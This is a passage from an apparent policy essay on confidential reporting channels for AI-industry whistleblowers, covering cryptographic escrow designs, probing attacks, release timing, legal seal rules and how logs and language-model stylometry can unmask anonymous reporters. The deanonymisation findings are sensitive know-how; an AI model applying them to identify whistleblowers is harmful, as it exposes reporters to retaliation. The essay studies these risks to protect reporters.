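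The holders then jointly turn the hidden description into a code. Identical descriptions produce identical codes, so each holder can look for matches. A small group of holders can't test a guess, such as a particular manager's name, because computing the code requires another secret key that exists only in pieces.

When a group of matching reports meets every threshold in the group, the holders combine their pieces, decrypt the accounts, look up the names, and send everything to a recipient chosen in advance. The recipient could be a legal service that removes obvious fakes and advises each reporter before introducing them to one another. The holders could also tell the reporters about the match, which would make it harder for the recipient to suppress the reports.

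Two reports match only if their descriptions are identical, which is easier to achieve with a person's name than with an AI incident. A looser rule, such as requiring the same developer and any two other matching answers, creates a problem that Arun and colleagues leave to future work. Report A may match B, and B may match C, when A and C have too little in common to match. It is then unclear whether the three reports count as a group.

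Callisto's design suggests a way around this for a threshold of two. Its users can identify the accused by email address, phone number or social media page, and two reports match if any of these agree. An AI escrow could similarly make a separate code from the developer's name and each pair of other answers. Four other questions would give six codes, and two reports would match if they shared any of them. The escrow should leave out any pair that includes "don't know", or two reports could match partly because both people gave that answer.

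Reporters can update their accounts in Secure Allegation Escrows, but they can't always withdraw a report or change its threshold. If they could, someone might file a false report to look for matches and then delete the evidence. Callisto's design lets people edit or delete entries at any time, which is better for a frightened reporter but easier to abuse.

### What dishonest holders can learn

If two of the five holders are dishonest and pool everything they have, they cannot read a report or find out who filed it or whom it accuses, though three dishonest holders could read everything. The two can see who has registered, when each report arrives and what its threshold is. When thresholds are higher than two, they may also see that certain reports match before the escrow releases them.

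A report's arrival time could be enough to identify the reporter. If an AI escrow receives one report a month and one arrives two days after an incident, a manager who learns of the report from a holder will have a good idea what it concerns. Arun and colleagues propose that honest holders file decoy reports at random times, with descriptions that can't match anything real. If holders filed about one decoy a day, a report that arrived just after an incident would probably be a decoy.

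A single holder can also obstruct the system by refusing to take part in the matching calculations, which need all five holders even though three pieces are enough to rebuild a secret. The others can identify that holder and continue without it, but the group can then tolerate only one dishonest member instead of two.

Arun and colleagues tested a prototype on up to nine servers, in places as far apart as Virginia, São Paulo and Mumbai, with a million reports already in the database. Registering a key took tens of seconds, mostly because the servers had to exchange messages over long distances. The prototype processed fewer than four reports a minute, which is more than enough for an AI escrow that receives a few reports a month. Someone with ten keys a year can trigger at most 50 of the computationally intensive joint calculations, so flooding the system with junk would be hard.

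### How WhoToo and Callisto differ

*Cryptography for #MeToo* (Kuykendall, Krawczyk and Rabin, 2019) proposes a design called WhoToo and explains it with an analogy to sealed envelopes. Each accuser writes the accused's name on the outside of an envelope and puts her own name inside. A clerk sorts the envelopes into piles by the name on the outside and opens a pile when it reaches a fixed number, say three. WhoToo replaces the clerk with a group of servers and also hides the accused's name.

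WhoToo uses a group signature to check that a reporter has registered. The signature proves that some member of a group signed a message without revealing which one. A set number of servers can together trace the signature to a person, but they only do so once there are enough matching accusations.

The servers count accusations using an encrypted polynomial in which every accusation adds a root. Suppose the threshold is two, two people have accused person 3, and one has accused person 8. The polynomial is (*x* − 3)²(*x* − 8). Its derivative is zero at 3 but not at 8, so only person 3 has been accused twice. The servers can test this without decrypting the polynomial.

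This calculation gets longer as reports accumulate. According to Arun and colleagues, adding a report to the *N* already there takes 3*N* + *q* + 1 joint exponentiations, where *q* is the threshold. These operations are demanding for the servers, and with a threshold of three, the first thousand reports would need about 1.5 million of them, compared with at most 5,000 in Secure Allegation Escrows. WhoToo also doesn't limit how many reports each person can file, so an attacker could slow it down by filing junk.

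In return, WhoToo reveals less before release. As long as the number of corrupt servers stays below its limit, they learn only the total number of reports. That may be a good trade for an AI escrow with a few hundred reports, where the overhead is lower and knowing that two reports match could reveal a lot.

Callisto's 2018 design is simpler. Two key servers, each with half of a secret key, help the reporter's browser turn the accused's name into a code without learning the name. The code defines a straight line, and the reporter's account number determines a point on it. One point isn't enough to work out the line, but if a second person names the same accused, their report adds another point, and the two points reveal the key to both reports. A second report from the same account produces the same point, so one account can't unlock anything by filing twice.

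A lawyer's key also protects each report, so only the lawyer can use the two points. Callisto's staff never have that key, and the design relies on attorney-client privilege to protect what the lawyer reads.

| | Secure Allegation Escrows | WhoToo | Callisto's 2018 design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Each reporter chooses | One number for everyone | Two |
| Joint work for each new report | Stays the same | Grows with the number of reports held | Stays the same |
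| Who can identify a reporter before release | A majority of holders acting together | A set number of servers acting together | The key servers know who is filing and when, but not whom they accuse |
| Who learns the name after release | The chosen recipient | A counsellor | A lawyer assigned to the reporter |

Kuykendall and colleagues found three weaknesses in Callisto's design. A malicious user can force a match by filing under a made-up identity or someone else's. If that user works with someone who can see the database, the two can count the reports against any named person. Someone who controls a key server can see when each user files. Arun and colleagues add that if a wrongdoer learns that his victim filed a report soon after the offence, he can probably guess what it says.

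Callisto stored only a scrambled combination of a user's email address and a four-digit PIN. Someone with the database and the right email address could try all 10,000 PINs in about 17 minutes, at a tenth of a second each. So Rajan and colleagues seem too optimistic in believing that Callisto could not tell a court what a particular person had done on its site.

Rajan and colleagues had practical objections to Secure Allegation Escrows. People find it hard to trust a group when it is unclear who is to blame if something goes wrong, and paying organisations to join the group may give the payer influence over them. They also thought it unreasonable to ask someone in distress to choose a threshold. The registration authority would also learn who was likely to use the service. Registering every employee would solve this last problem, but an outside non-profit can't make AI developers do that.

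### What Psst runs and what Harvard built

Psst launched its encrypted deposit box, the Psst Safe, in January 2025. TIME reported that depositors chose their industry, employer and subject from drop-down menus, and that Psst's lawyers compared the answers. A lawyer had the decryption key, and Gibson acknowledged limitations, including the risk that someone would sue for it. Psst built the Safe on Hush Line, software for sending encrypted tips. Hush Line carries messages in only one direction, so follow-up conversations had to move to an app such as Signal.

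According to Psst, depositors to the Safe can now wait for a match, send their information to Psst's lawyers at once, or keep a dated record that nobody else sees. Those who choose either of the first two must confirm that they want legal advice, which strengthens the claim to privilege. *Psst*, AIWI's guide to the service for AI insiders, adds that the Safe does not accept bulk deposits of documents.

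Psst's *Whistleblower Support Directory* asks depositors a few questions so that Psst's legal team knows whether to decrypt their information. The lawyers can therefore open a deposit before it matches another, and people who choose to wait for a match must trust them not to. Psst should tell depositors this, because they may assume that encryption prevents early opening.

In 2025, Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab worked with Psst on the Rendezvous Protocol, a system that would prevent early opening. Trapp, a senior engineer at the lab, explains that the reporter's device encrypts the report so that only the final recipient can read it, then splits the encrypted text among independent servers. The reporter tags the report with a company and an issue, such as "AI safety". When enough reports share both tags, the servers send their fragments to the recipient, who reassembles and decrypts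 them.

A group of corrupt servers would have only encrypted text and would still need the recipient's key to read it, unlike a dishonest majority in Secure Allegation Escrows. But the recipient sets the threshold, so a reporter can't ask for more people to come forward before their report is released.

Tags as broad as "AI safety" would also let unrelated reports about the same developer match. The protocol would work better with tags for the model and the test, or with the six codes described above.

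The lab also explored secure hardware, which runs the matching software in a sealed part of the processor that even the machine's owner can't inspect. Before sending anything, the reporter's device can check which software is running there. This protects the reporter against a dishonest administrator but requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. Trapp notes that some manufacturers have a history of security flaws, and she suggests combining hardware from several manufacturers with the Rendezvous Protocol.

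Rajan and colleagues warned about too much automation when they reviewed EConfidante, an earlier escrow based on secure hardware. The system seemed to leave no room for a person to spot a false claim or ask what a victim wanted. It also stored reports in a permanent ledger, so nobody could delete them, and a software update might have made old reports impossible to match.

The lab has published working prototypes of its tools, but Psst's descriptions of the Safe give no indication that depositors are using the Rendezvous Protocol yet.

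### Proving employment without giving a name

An escrow open to anyone will attract hoaxes, but asking for a staff card would identify the reporter to the recipient, and a subpoena can reveal whatever the recipient knows. The lab prototyped three ways for reporters to prove a connection with a company without giving a name.

| Method | What it proves | What others may learn | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
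| Connecting from the company's network | Someone was on that network recently | The employer may record the connection, though not its true destination | Visitors may use the network too, and small companies may not have identifiable addresses |
| Using a work email address that another website has already verified | Someone controls, or once controlled, a company address | The recipient learns the company but not the name or full address | She may have left long ago |
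| Checking the digital signature on a work email | Someone can send email from a company address | The employer may keep a copy of the harmless-looking message, and the checking service receives an email that normally shows her address | Former staff no longer have access |

The network method conflicts with Psst's own *Safe* page, which tells visitors to leave if they are using a work device or network, because their employer may already have logged the visit. Disguising the destination helps hide the visit in the network's records, but not from any monitoring software the employer has installed on the device. The second method is probably the safest for most AI insiders, because it sends nothing through the employer's systems and works for people who have left the company.

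None of these methods shows that the reporter saw what she describes. A receptionist and a safety researcher would get the same proof. A credential showing that the reporter is on the safety team would be more persuasive, but it would leave far fewer people who could have made the report.

Proof of employment also doesn't show that two reports came from two people. If one employee can obtain two credentials, she can match her own report. The accused manager can get a credential too, because he works there.

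### When the accused files a report

In a probing attack, someone files a false report to find out whether genuine ones exist. In an example from Kuykendall and colleagues, the threshold is three and Bob accuses himself twice under false names. If the escrow then contacts him as one of three matching accusers, he knows that someone else has reported him. Registration stops him from inventing accusers, but he could still ask two friends to accuse him.

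WhoToo and Secure Allegation Escrows both give the friends' names to the recipient when reports are released, to deter them from filing false ones. This works only if the friends have something to fear from being named. An employee who files a false report at her manager's request may expect a reward from him instead. Arun and colleagues accept that deterrence requires effective legal penalties.

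Letting people choose their own thresholds makes another attack possible. A manager could file a report against himself with a threshold of 50 and bribe one holder to look for matches. His report would almost certainly never be released, so he could search at little risk. Secure Allegation Escrows prevents this by comparing reports only if they need the same number of additional matches. His report needs 49, while a genuine report with a threshold of two needs one, so the two are not compared. To find the genuine report, he would have to file with a threshold of two. That would release both reports, and the recipient would get his name along with the genuine reporter's.

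Psst can't rely on this deterrent, because its depositors can stay anonymous throughout. A manager could deposit a complaint about himself and ask Psst to contact him only if it matched. Even a cautious message from a lawyer would then tell him that someone else had reported him. Psst could make such messages less revealing by also contacting randomly chosen depositors whose reports had not matched. Before replying to the later depositor, its lawyers could also ask the earlier one whether she thinks the second report is genuine.

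Naming reporters when an AI escrow releases their reports makes probing the escrow riskier, but naming them may drive away the people it most needs, because most people who contact a service like Psst want to stay anonymous.

### Pseudonyms and the EU Directive

Pseudonyms offer a compromise. In *Beyond the Anonymous Inbox*, Wechta, Kutyłowski and colleagues (2026) designed a reporting system around the EU's Whistleblower Directive. The directive requires channels to protect the reporter's identity, accept reports only from people entitled to make them, meet deadlines and keep records that an auditor can check. People enrol in a separate step, then report under a pseudonym tied to someone entitled to use the channel. The system reveals the person's identity only under controlled conditions.

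An auditable log records how the recipient handles each report. Wechta and colleagues separate procedure from substance, so one audit can check whether the recipient met its deadlines and another can examine how it judged the case. They spread trust among several bodies, and either a state or a single organisation could run the system. The Directive does not require channels to match reports, so an escrow would have to add matching.

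Pseudonyms may matter most where the law limits anonymity. Kutyłowski and Wechta (2026) note that the Directive lets member states ban anonymous reports. They also find that no pseudonym tool developed for official identity systems addresses every threat to a reporting channel.

An AI escrow could give each person one pseudonym, which would show that two matching reports came from different people without naming them. The escrow's holders could agree to reveal a name only if a majority concluded that the report was a deliberate probe. This would suit AI insiders better than revealing every name at release, but the rules would have to define a probe narrowly so that an engineer who honestly misread a log would keep her anonymity.

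## Deciding when a report is released

An escrow releases a report when enough other reports match it. An intermediary can also release a report on a set date, when the reporter asks, or after an event such as the reporter leaving the company. Before choosing among these, a designer needs to know who is meant to wait for the report.

### Three kinds of delay

| Delay | What it protects | What it costs |
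|---|---|---|
| Before anyone reads the report | The reporter, from leaks, subpoenas and dishonest staff at the intermediary | Nobody can investigate, secure evidence or see that the matter is urgent |
| Before the employer learns of it | The reporter, from retaliation; the evidence, from deletion | The company cannot fix a hazard it has not noticed |
| Before the public learns of it | Trade secrets, the reputation of the accused, and anyone whom attackers could harm using the details | Users and other developers cannot protect themselves, and the company is under less pressure to act |

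An encrypted escrow imposes all three delays, which is more than many reporters need. As in American fraud suits, someone who mainly fears her manager could let a regulator read her report today, as long as the regulator waits to tell the company.

### Fraud suits under seal

If a developer sold a model to a federal agency after lying about its safety tests, an insider could sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act. She would file her complaint with a court under seal and give the government a copy with substantially all of her evidence. The government would then have at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over the case, and the court could extend the seal for good cause. After the government decides, the court would unseal the complaint and the company would receive it.

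The seal usually lasts much longer than 60 days. *Digging Into FCA Stats* (Mayrell, 2021) analysed Justice Department data on cases that ended between January 2009 and June 2020. Courts unsealed 28% of them in the first year and 31% in the second. The other 41% stayed sealed for more than two years, and 12% for more than four. The data leave out cases that were still sealed in June 2020, so the typical wait may be longer.

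The employer often learns of a case before the public does. More than a quarter of the cases ended under seal or within a month of unsealing, many through an agreement the company reached while the case was still secret.

In *ACLU v. Holder* (2011), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave four reasons for the seal: it lets the government check whether it is already investigating, gives the government time to decide whether to join the case, avoids tipping off the suspect, and protects the defendant's reputation. The seal also temporarily hides the reporter's name, but that is not its purpose, and the court added that every complaint is eventually unsealed.

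People who drop their suits have asked judges to keep their names secret, usually without success. In *John Doe v. Care One, LLC et al* (2021), heard in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, the reporter owned or ran nursing homes that competed with the defendants. He feared that he would struggle to hire staff and win contracts if people knew he had sued. The judge ruled that possible economic loss was not severe enough to justify anonymity. She added that he had given up the right to sue again over the same claims, and that the defendants could not rely on this without knowing who he was. According to Courthouse News, another judge told a man worried about his career that the law does not suggest the seal on his suit exists to protect his identity.

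People accused in a report sometimes get more confidentiality than those who reported them. *Federal Court Orders Redaction of Physician-Defendants' Names in Dismissed FCA Qui Tam* (Auten, Sievert and Stuart, 2026) describes a suit filed in May 2021 against Health First, a Florida healthcare company, and later against two of its surgeons. The government requested ten extensions before declining to join in February 2026, and the reporters dropped the case. In July a judge ordered the surgeons' names removed from the public files, which most courts don't do, but the case is still known by the name of one of the reporters.

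The government declines about three-quarters of the cases it decides on, so most of these reporters are named in a case it has chosen not to pursue. Even so, whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits in the year to September 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B*. They can earn a share of what the government recovers. SB 53 offers no reward, so AI insiders may be less willing to accept being named. A channel that copies the seal should tell reporters at the start whether it will ever release their names.

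These suits also face a constitutional challenge. Littler's *Don't Close the Compliance Manual Yet* (2026) reports that on 1 September a federal appeals court threw out a ruling that they were unconstitutional. Law360's *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges* notes, however, that the court left other constitutional objections undecided.

### The SEC's 120-day rule

An employee who suspects her company of misleading investors may want to give it a chance to correct the problem before she goes to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). But the SEC pays awards for original information, and a colleague might report it first. Under the 120-day rule, if she reports internally and then sends the SEC the same information within 120 days, the agency treats her report as if it had arrived the day she told the company.

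Suppose an employee reports to her company's compliance department on 1 March, and a colleague tells the SEC the same thing on 1 April. If she reports to the SEC by 29 June, she still counts as having reported first. The SEC (2011) added other reasons to go to the company first. If the company investigates and passes its findings to the SEC, she gets credit for everything it found, which can increase her award.

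The rule also covers people who go to another federal agency first, and PubKGroup reported the first award to someone who had done so. However, the 120-day deadline for writing to the SEC is strict. In a 2025 SEC case, a claimant whose information had reached another agency through a news reporter did not qualify under the rule because he or she missed the deadline.

The rule preserves the employee's priority for an award, but it doesn't protect her job. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the ban on retaliation in the law that created these awards covers only people who have reported to the SEC. If the company dismisses her in week three, before she has reported to the SEC, she has to rely on other laws.

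She can also lose the award by waiting. eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*, the current text of the rule, counts a report as voluntary only if she makes it before investigators ask her or her lawyer about the subject. If her account is still in a private escrow when they ask, she may be too late. The date she deposited it doesn't count as her reporting date either, because the escrow is neither her company's compliance system nor a government agency.

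The Justice Department has a 120-day period too, but it applies to the company. Under a pilot programme that began in 2024, a company can usually avoid prosecution if it reports itself as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 120 days after an internal complaint. It can still qualify if the whistleblower reaches the department first. But the whistleblower can earn an award only for misconduct the government doesn't already know about. Debevoise warns that this limit on awards encourages employees to go straight to the department without telling the company.

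The SEC's approach would suit AI better, because a developer can usually fix a hazard faster than a regulator can. Congress could pass a law that dates an insider's report from the day she deposits it with an approved escrow, as long as she sends it to a regulator within 120 days. If the law also banned retaliation from that day, it would close the gap that *Digital Realty* left.

### Deadlines for software flaws

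Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software usually tell the maker at once and delay only the public announcement. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, gives the maker 90 days to fix one, or seven days if attackers are already using it. If the maker meets the deadline, the team waits 30 days after the fix before publishing the details, so that users can install it. Otherwise, the team normally publishes without waiting for a fix. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists.

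These deadlines work because the maker can't stop publication by doing nothing. An AI intermediary could similarly tell a developer about a weakness in its test environments, allow 90 days to fix it, and then publish a version of the report without details that point to the reporter.

But the researcher who finds a software flaw usually doesn't work for the company that made the software, and signs the report. An AI insider would have to alert her own employer on the first day while hiding her identity. Some AI hazards also have no quick fix. If a model can help make a weapon, publishing the method after 90 days could do more harm than the developer's inaction.

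In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces the affected product and when the deadline expires about a week after reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw. An AI intermediary could do the same for a widely used model, but should not for an internal project that only a dozen people know about.

### Release by the reporter, or on a date

The simplest arrangement is to let the reporter decide when, if ever, to release her report. She writes a dated account, and nobody else reads it before she releases it. Psst offers this option, which suits someone who is unsure what she has seen or is waiting to see how her manager responds.

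If release waits until the reporter is ready, it may never happen. Ayres and Unkovic discuss archives that open after a person's death or a set number of years, and point out that these guard against a change of mind as well as against death. An insider might set a release date now because she expects to lose her nerve later. They also describe a website that sends out a user's messages, as if she had died, unless she logs in to stop it. An AI incident reporting channel that worked this way would release a report if the reporter couldn't log in because she was in prison or hospital, but also if she simply forgot her password, so it should send several reminders first.

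Their escrow would let a depositor speed up the release of her report at any time, but they lean slightly towards forbidding her to withdraw it for the first year or two, to deter people from probing for matches. The case for allowing withdrawal is stronger for AI insiders, because a reporter may learn that she misread a log, and keeping a false accusation in storage would help nobody.

Releasing a report after the reporter leaves the company protects her salary, but not her references, her equity or her chances of working for another developer. The timing can also identify her. If 12 people knew about an incident, one resigned in March and the report came out in April, the company will suspect the one who resigned. She would be safer choosing a date at least several months after her departure, ideally after others who knew have left too, but by then the company may have released the model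 she was worried about.

### Evidence and legal time limits

A dated account records what the reporter remembers, but the company's logs may be gone by the time anyone reads it. A regulator who reads the report immediately can order the company to keep its logs, though the order may itself reveal that someone has reported. If the report is held in an escrow that nobody can open, nobody can use it to request that the logs be kept.

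The delay can also be unfair to the accused. Ayres and Unkovic observe that he can question the accuser only after the report is released, when she may have forgotten details that would have helped him. The deposit form should therefore ask for facts that count against the accusation, such as who might have approved a skipped test.

Legal time limits continue to run while a report is in a private escrow. If a listed company punishes someone for reporting fraud against its shareholders, that person has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Someone suing under the False Claims Act generally has six years from the fraud to file under seal, and depositing the same account with a non-profit doesn't extend that deadline.

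Ayres and Unkovic propose that the escrow warn depositors when a time limit is about to expire, which might persuade some to complain directly. An escrow that can't read its reports can't determine which limits apply, but the reporter's device could calculate the main dates when she makes the deposit and remind her, without sending them to anyone. She should keep those reminders off her work calendar.

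### How timing identifies the reporter

A report's arrival time can reveal its author even if the text does not. In the earlier example, 12 people could open a log, and three of them, including the manager, attended the meeting where he decided to tell nobody. Suppose an anonymous report describes only the log. The manager knows he didn't write it, so he has 11 suspects. If they are all equally likely to have reported, there is an 18% chance that one of the other two people at the meeting wrote it.

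Suppose he learns that the report arrived the day after the meeting. Assume that someone who reports because of the meeting has a 30% chance of doing so the next day, while each of the other nine is equally likely to report on any of 60 days. The chance that it was one of the two rises to (2 × 0.3) ÷ (2 × 0.3 + 9 × 1/60), or 80%.

Batching helps by hiding the exact day a report arrived. If the manager knows only that the report arrived in the 30 days after the meeting, and both attendees would certainly have reported within that time, the chance falls to 31%. If he knows only that it arrived during the 60 days, the chance returns to 18%.

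Ayres and Unkovic recommend the same approach for statistics, publishing totals on a fixed schedule, such as twice a semester. They add that each total must cover a large group. A professor who has just harassed a student may conclude that she reported him if the law school's total rises by one, but he would learn very little from the same increase in Yale's total. An AI reporting channel should therefore avoid publishing counts for a single developer's safety team.

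A batch of one report hides little, so the intermediary could also wait until it has a minimum number of reports. If it receives one report a month about a developer, a minimum of five would delay a report by up to four months.

Random delays protect reporters less than they seem to. Ayres and Unkovic warn that even with a random lag, a harasser may guess that his most recent victim reported him. A manager at an AI company could make a similar guess if only one thing has gone wrong on his team that year. A random delay works best when several incidents, each with different witnesses, could have prompted the report.

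Registering all staff when they join and filing decoy reports both help to hide when a real report is deposited. Arun and colleagues would require anyone who files decoys to register under a real identity and sign a contract promising that no decoy will be released. Neither measure hides when a report is released, and a regulator may call the company at that point. The regulator can help by asking for several months of records from several teams, instead of one log from one day.

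### When the danger is imminent

Suppose an engineer learns on a Friday that a test environment has an open route to the internet, and that a powerful model will start running in it on Monday. A channel that holds her report until a colleague files a matching one, or until the next monthly batch, fails at its most important task, because the warning could arrive after the model has started running. SB 53 gives developers only 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

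Ayres and Unkovic accept that even a short delay can expose other people to harm, but argue that the depositor would probably have stayed silent without the escrow. That is a fair defence of an escrow for past harassment, but it is much less convincing when the intermediary could prevent the harm with a phone call. There are three main ways to deal with such cases, and an AI channel probably needs all of them.

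One option is to ask screening questions before the report is deposited. The page could ask whether anyone might be seriously hurt, or a model might escape, within the next month. If the person reporting answers yes, the page would tell her how to reach a lawyer, the Attorney General's hotline or someone at the company who can stop the test. Her answers should stay on her device, since a "yes" stored elsewhere would help anyone trying to work out what she reported.

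This fails if she doesn't know about Monday's run, or answers no because she is too frightened to report directly. A danger can also become urgent after the deposit, such as when the company decides to release the model early. The channel should therefore repeat the questions every month. It should also accept urgent reports, because if it refuses one, she may tell nobody.

Another option is an override that the reporter agrees to when she deposits her report. It could let her release the report herself with one click. Nobody else could open it, but it would stay sealed if she were ill or lost her nerve. The override could instead let someone else decide, but that person would need a key to read the report, and a hacker who stole the key could read it too. Splitting the key among five holders, any three of whom can open the report, reduces this risk. However, someone would have to reach three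 of them, possibly outside working hours, and give them a reason to look. Three holders could also open a report on a false pretext, so the system should record every opening and tell the reporter about it.

If the reader is a lawyer, professional rules also affect whether they can release a report. The American Bar Association's model rules let lawyers reveal a client's confidences to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. California's exception is narrower because it requires a criminal act. An open network route is not a crime, so a California lawyer might have to stay silent unless the engineer had agreed to the override in advance.

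The remaining option is to warn the developer about the hazard without revealing the source. The intermediary could call the developer on Saturday and advise it to check the internet connections of its test environments before starting any new runs. This is often all the company needs to know to prevent the harm.

A warning about network settings identifies the engineer who reported the problem if she was the only one who had looked at them that week. Sending the warning to every developer hides which company she works for, but it might also tell attackers where to look. A vague warning is easy to ignore, particularly if checking means postponing an expensive run. The intermediary could make urgent calls less conspicuous by also giving developers routine safety advice throughout the year.

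For the open network route, the intermediary should try the anonymous warning first, and go to a regulator if the developer hasn't confirmed by Sunday that it has closed the route. The engineer should choose in advance what happens if even the warning would expose her. If the intermediary intends to act without her consent when lives are at stake, the deposit page has to say so, even though this will deter some people from using it.

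## Keeping the report from identifying its author

Delaying a report can hide when it was written, but its contents may still identify the author. Removing the author's name does little to protect them if only a few people knew what the report describes.

### Six people and one test result

Suppose a model fails a safety test, and a manager tells his team to rerun the test until the model passes. Six people saw the first result. One of them reports this anonymously, and the company later obtains a copy of the report. The company starts with six suspects, then checks its logs to see who had access to each detail.

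| Detail in the report | Who had access |
|---|---|
| The model failed the test | All six |
| It failed 14% of the time (a draft figure, later corrected to 12%) | Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev |
| An engineer objected to the rerun in a chat channel | Chloe, Dev, Ella |
| The test ran on a server borrowed from another team | Ben, Chloe, Femi |

At least three people knew each detail, but only Chloe had access to all four. Leaving out the draft figure wouldn't have helped her, because nobody else had access to both the chat channel and the server record. If she had left out the server record instead, Dev would also have been a suspect. Chloe can't work out which details would identify her before she reports, because the company has the logs and she doesn't. It is safest for her to include only what she is sure the whole group knew, and to avoid opening more files to look for evidence, since the logs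 will show that too.

The logs can be misleading, because Ben may have told Dev about the server over lunch, and Dev could then have written the whole report. But a manager can make someone's life difficult without being certain who wrote it, and may pick the wrong person.

A company can now automate this comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to hunt down internal leakers* cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI's security team gives a news article to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack and email. The tool reportedly identifies files and channels that contain the leaked information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

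### Identifying authors from their writing

Writing style reveals more about who wrote a report when few people could have written it. Suppose an analysis finds that the report is four times as likely to be Chloe's writing as any other employee's. If any of 3,000 employees could have written it, the chance that she did rises from 0.03% to 0.13%, which is still too low to identify her. If only she and Dev could have written it, the chance rises from 50% to 80%.

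Language models have become good at identifying who wrote a text, even without a list of possible authors. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web search or writing samples. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for a machine learning conference in 2020. The organisers had never published the reviews or their authors' names, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments.

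The model recognises people whose writing was probably in its training data. It named none of the conference reviewers it rated as completely unfamiliar and 76% of those it rated as very familiar. On Reddit, it correctly attributed 2% of comments by people who had not posted in the same forum during the previous year and 69% of comments by those with more than 500 posts. Longer texts were generally easier to attribute. When the model gave a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time, so a user can tell which answers to take seriously.

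These results are worrying for AI insiders because many share a profession with the conference reviewers. A safety researcher with a dozen papers and a blog is much easier to recognise than a security engineer who has never published anything. Deleting the blog won't protect the researcher from being recognised by models already trained on it.

The style of a report can reveal which group its author belongs to, even if she has published little. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Kelsey Piper, the journalist who revealed OpenAI's exit agreements, describes testing an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. It named her from 125 words of an unpublished column. It could not identify a friend who had little writing online, but it guessed two other members of the friend's private chat group. Piper thinks people pick up writing habits from those around them. A wrong guess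 could therefore lead a company to the right team, or get an innocent colleague into trouble.

An employer knows who the suspects are and has years of their messages, advantages that these tests left out. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) came closer to this situation. Its software measured features such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary in up to 500 news articles by each target author. A language model then used these measurements to judge whether the target had written a new article. Half the test articles were by other people.

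When looking for one target author, the system scored 0.827, where 1 means it found all the target's articles and flagged no one else's. A simpler method that compared the texts' overall similarity scored 0.5. The system's score fell to 0.595 with three targets and 0.363 with ten. More writing samples improved the results up to about 300 per author, and most employees have sent their employer more messages than that.

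Zhang and Zhang used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and news articles tend to sound alike. Neither study gave a current model the work messages of six colleagues and asked which colleague had written a report. Anyone designing a reporting channel should assume that a current model would often identify the right person.

A writer's choice of subject is also a clue. Gloire and Mitra (*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, 2026) gave a model only the title and abstract of a scientific paper and the names of five experts in the field, one of whom had written it. The model ranked the right person first 42% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Twenty human researchers did the same task on a few papers each and scored 11%. The model did about equally well with the most junior and the most senior authors. If Chloe is known for worrying that models behave differently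 during tests, a report that frames the problem that way will point to her even if someone else rewords it.

Clues also add up over several messages. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names and links. When tuned so that 99% of its answers were correct, their system found the right account among about 89,000 for 45% of the profiles. An older method did so for 0.1%. The system relied mainly on what people had revealed about their jobs, education and interests. The people in this test had publicly linked their own accounts, so they were probably easier to find than someone trying to hide.

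In another test, on film forums, the system matched 3% of people who had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A reporter who answers an investigator's questions for months may similarly reveal more clues to her identity. Even if an escrow knows her by a single pseudonym, the final recipient should see a new one on each report, because anyone who can link her reports can combine the clues in them.

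### Whether rewriting helps

A reporter can ask a language model to rewrite her account, which hides some of her style but leaves the facts unchanged. Chloe would still be the only person who had access to all four details.

Desai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make the author's style harder to recognise without changing the meaning. In a smaller collection of private reviews, the share of authors whom two models could name fell from about 41% to 15%. On Reddit, Claude Opus 5.5's success rate fell only from 17% to 10%. Rewriting protected well-known writers the least. Of 34 stories by writers it knew very well, Opus 5.5 attributed 32 correctly before rewriting and an average of 27.5 after. Desai and colleagues did not report how well Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the study, identified authors from rewritten text.

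The instructions given to the rewriting model make a large difference. In Zhang and Zhang's test with one target, an ordinary paraphrase lowered the score only from 0.827 to 0.762, because it kept much of the sentence structure. When they had the system explain which features had identified the author, and told the rewriting model to change those features, the score fell to 0.561, slightly above the 0.5 of the simpler method.

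Another approach is to rewrite the text in a style that resembles a group's instead of one person's. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with students' forum posts in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*. They reduced each post to its main points and structure, then had a model write five versions, each based on examples from different students with a similar style. The system kept the version closest to the average. This made authors harder to identify, but the method has no formal guarantee of privacy and does not remove names or other identifying facts.

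Identifying details are hard to remove from a report. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) found that subtler details can still identify people after software has deleted explicit identifiers such as names. Differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much anyone can learn about one person, reduced this risk but made the text much less useful.

Software that rewrites a report to disguise the reporter's style is worth offering, but not as the main protection. It should run on her own device, because a company chatbot would expose the original to her employer, and an outside service might keep a copy. She should also check that the new version hasn't changed her claims, for example by turning "may have failed" into "failed". An intermediary that contacts the company should write its own short summary and never forward her text. This removes most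 traces of her style and lets the intermediary ask her which details she thinks only a few people knew.

### Coarse categories and what they leave out

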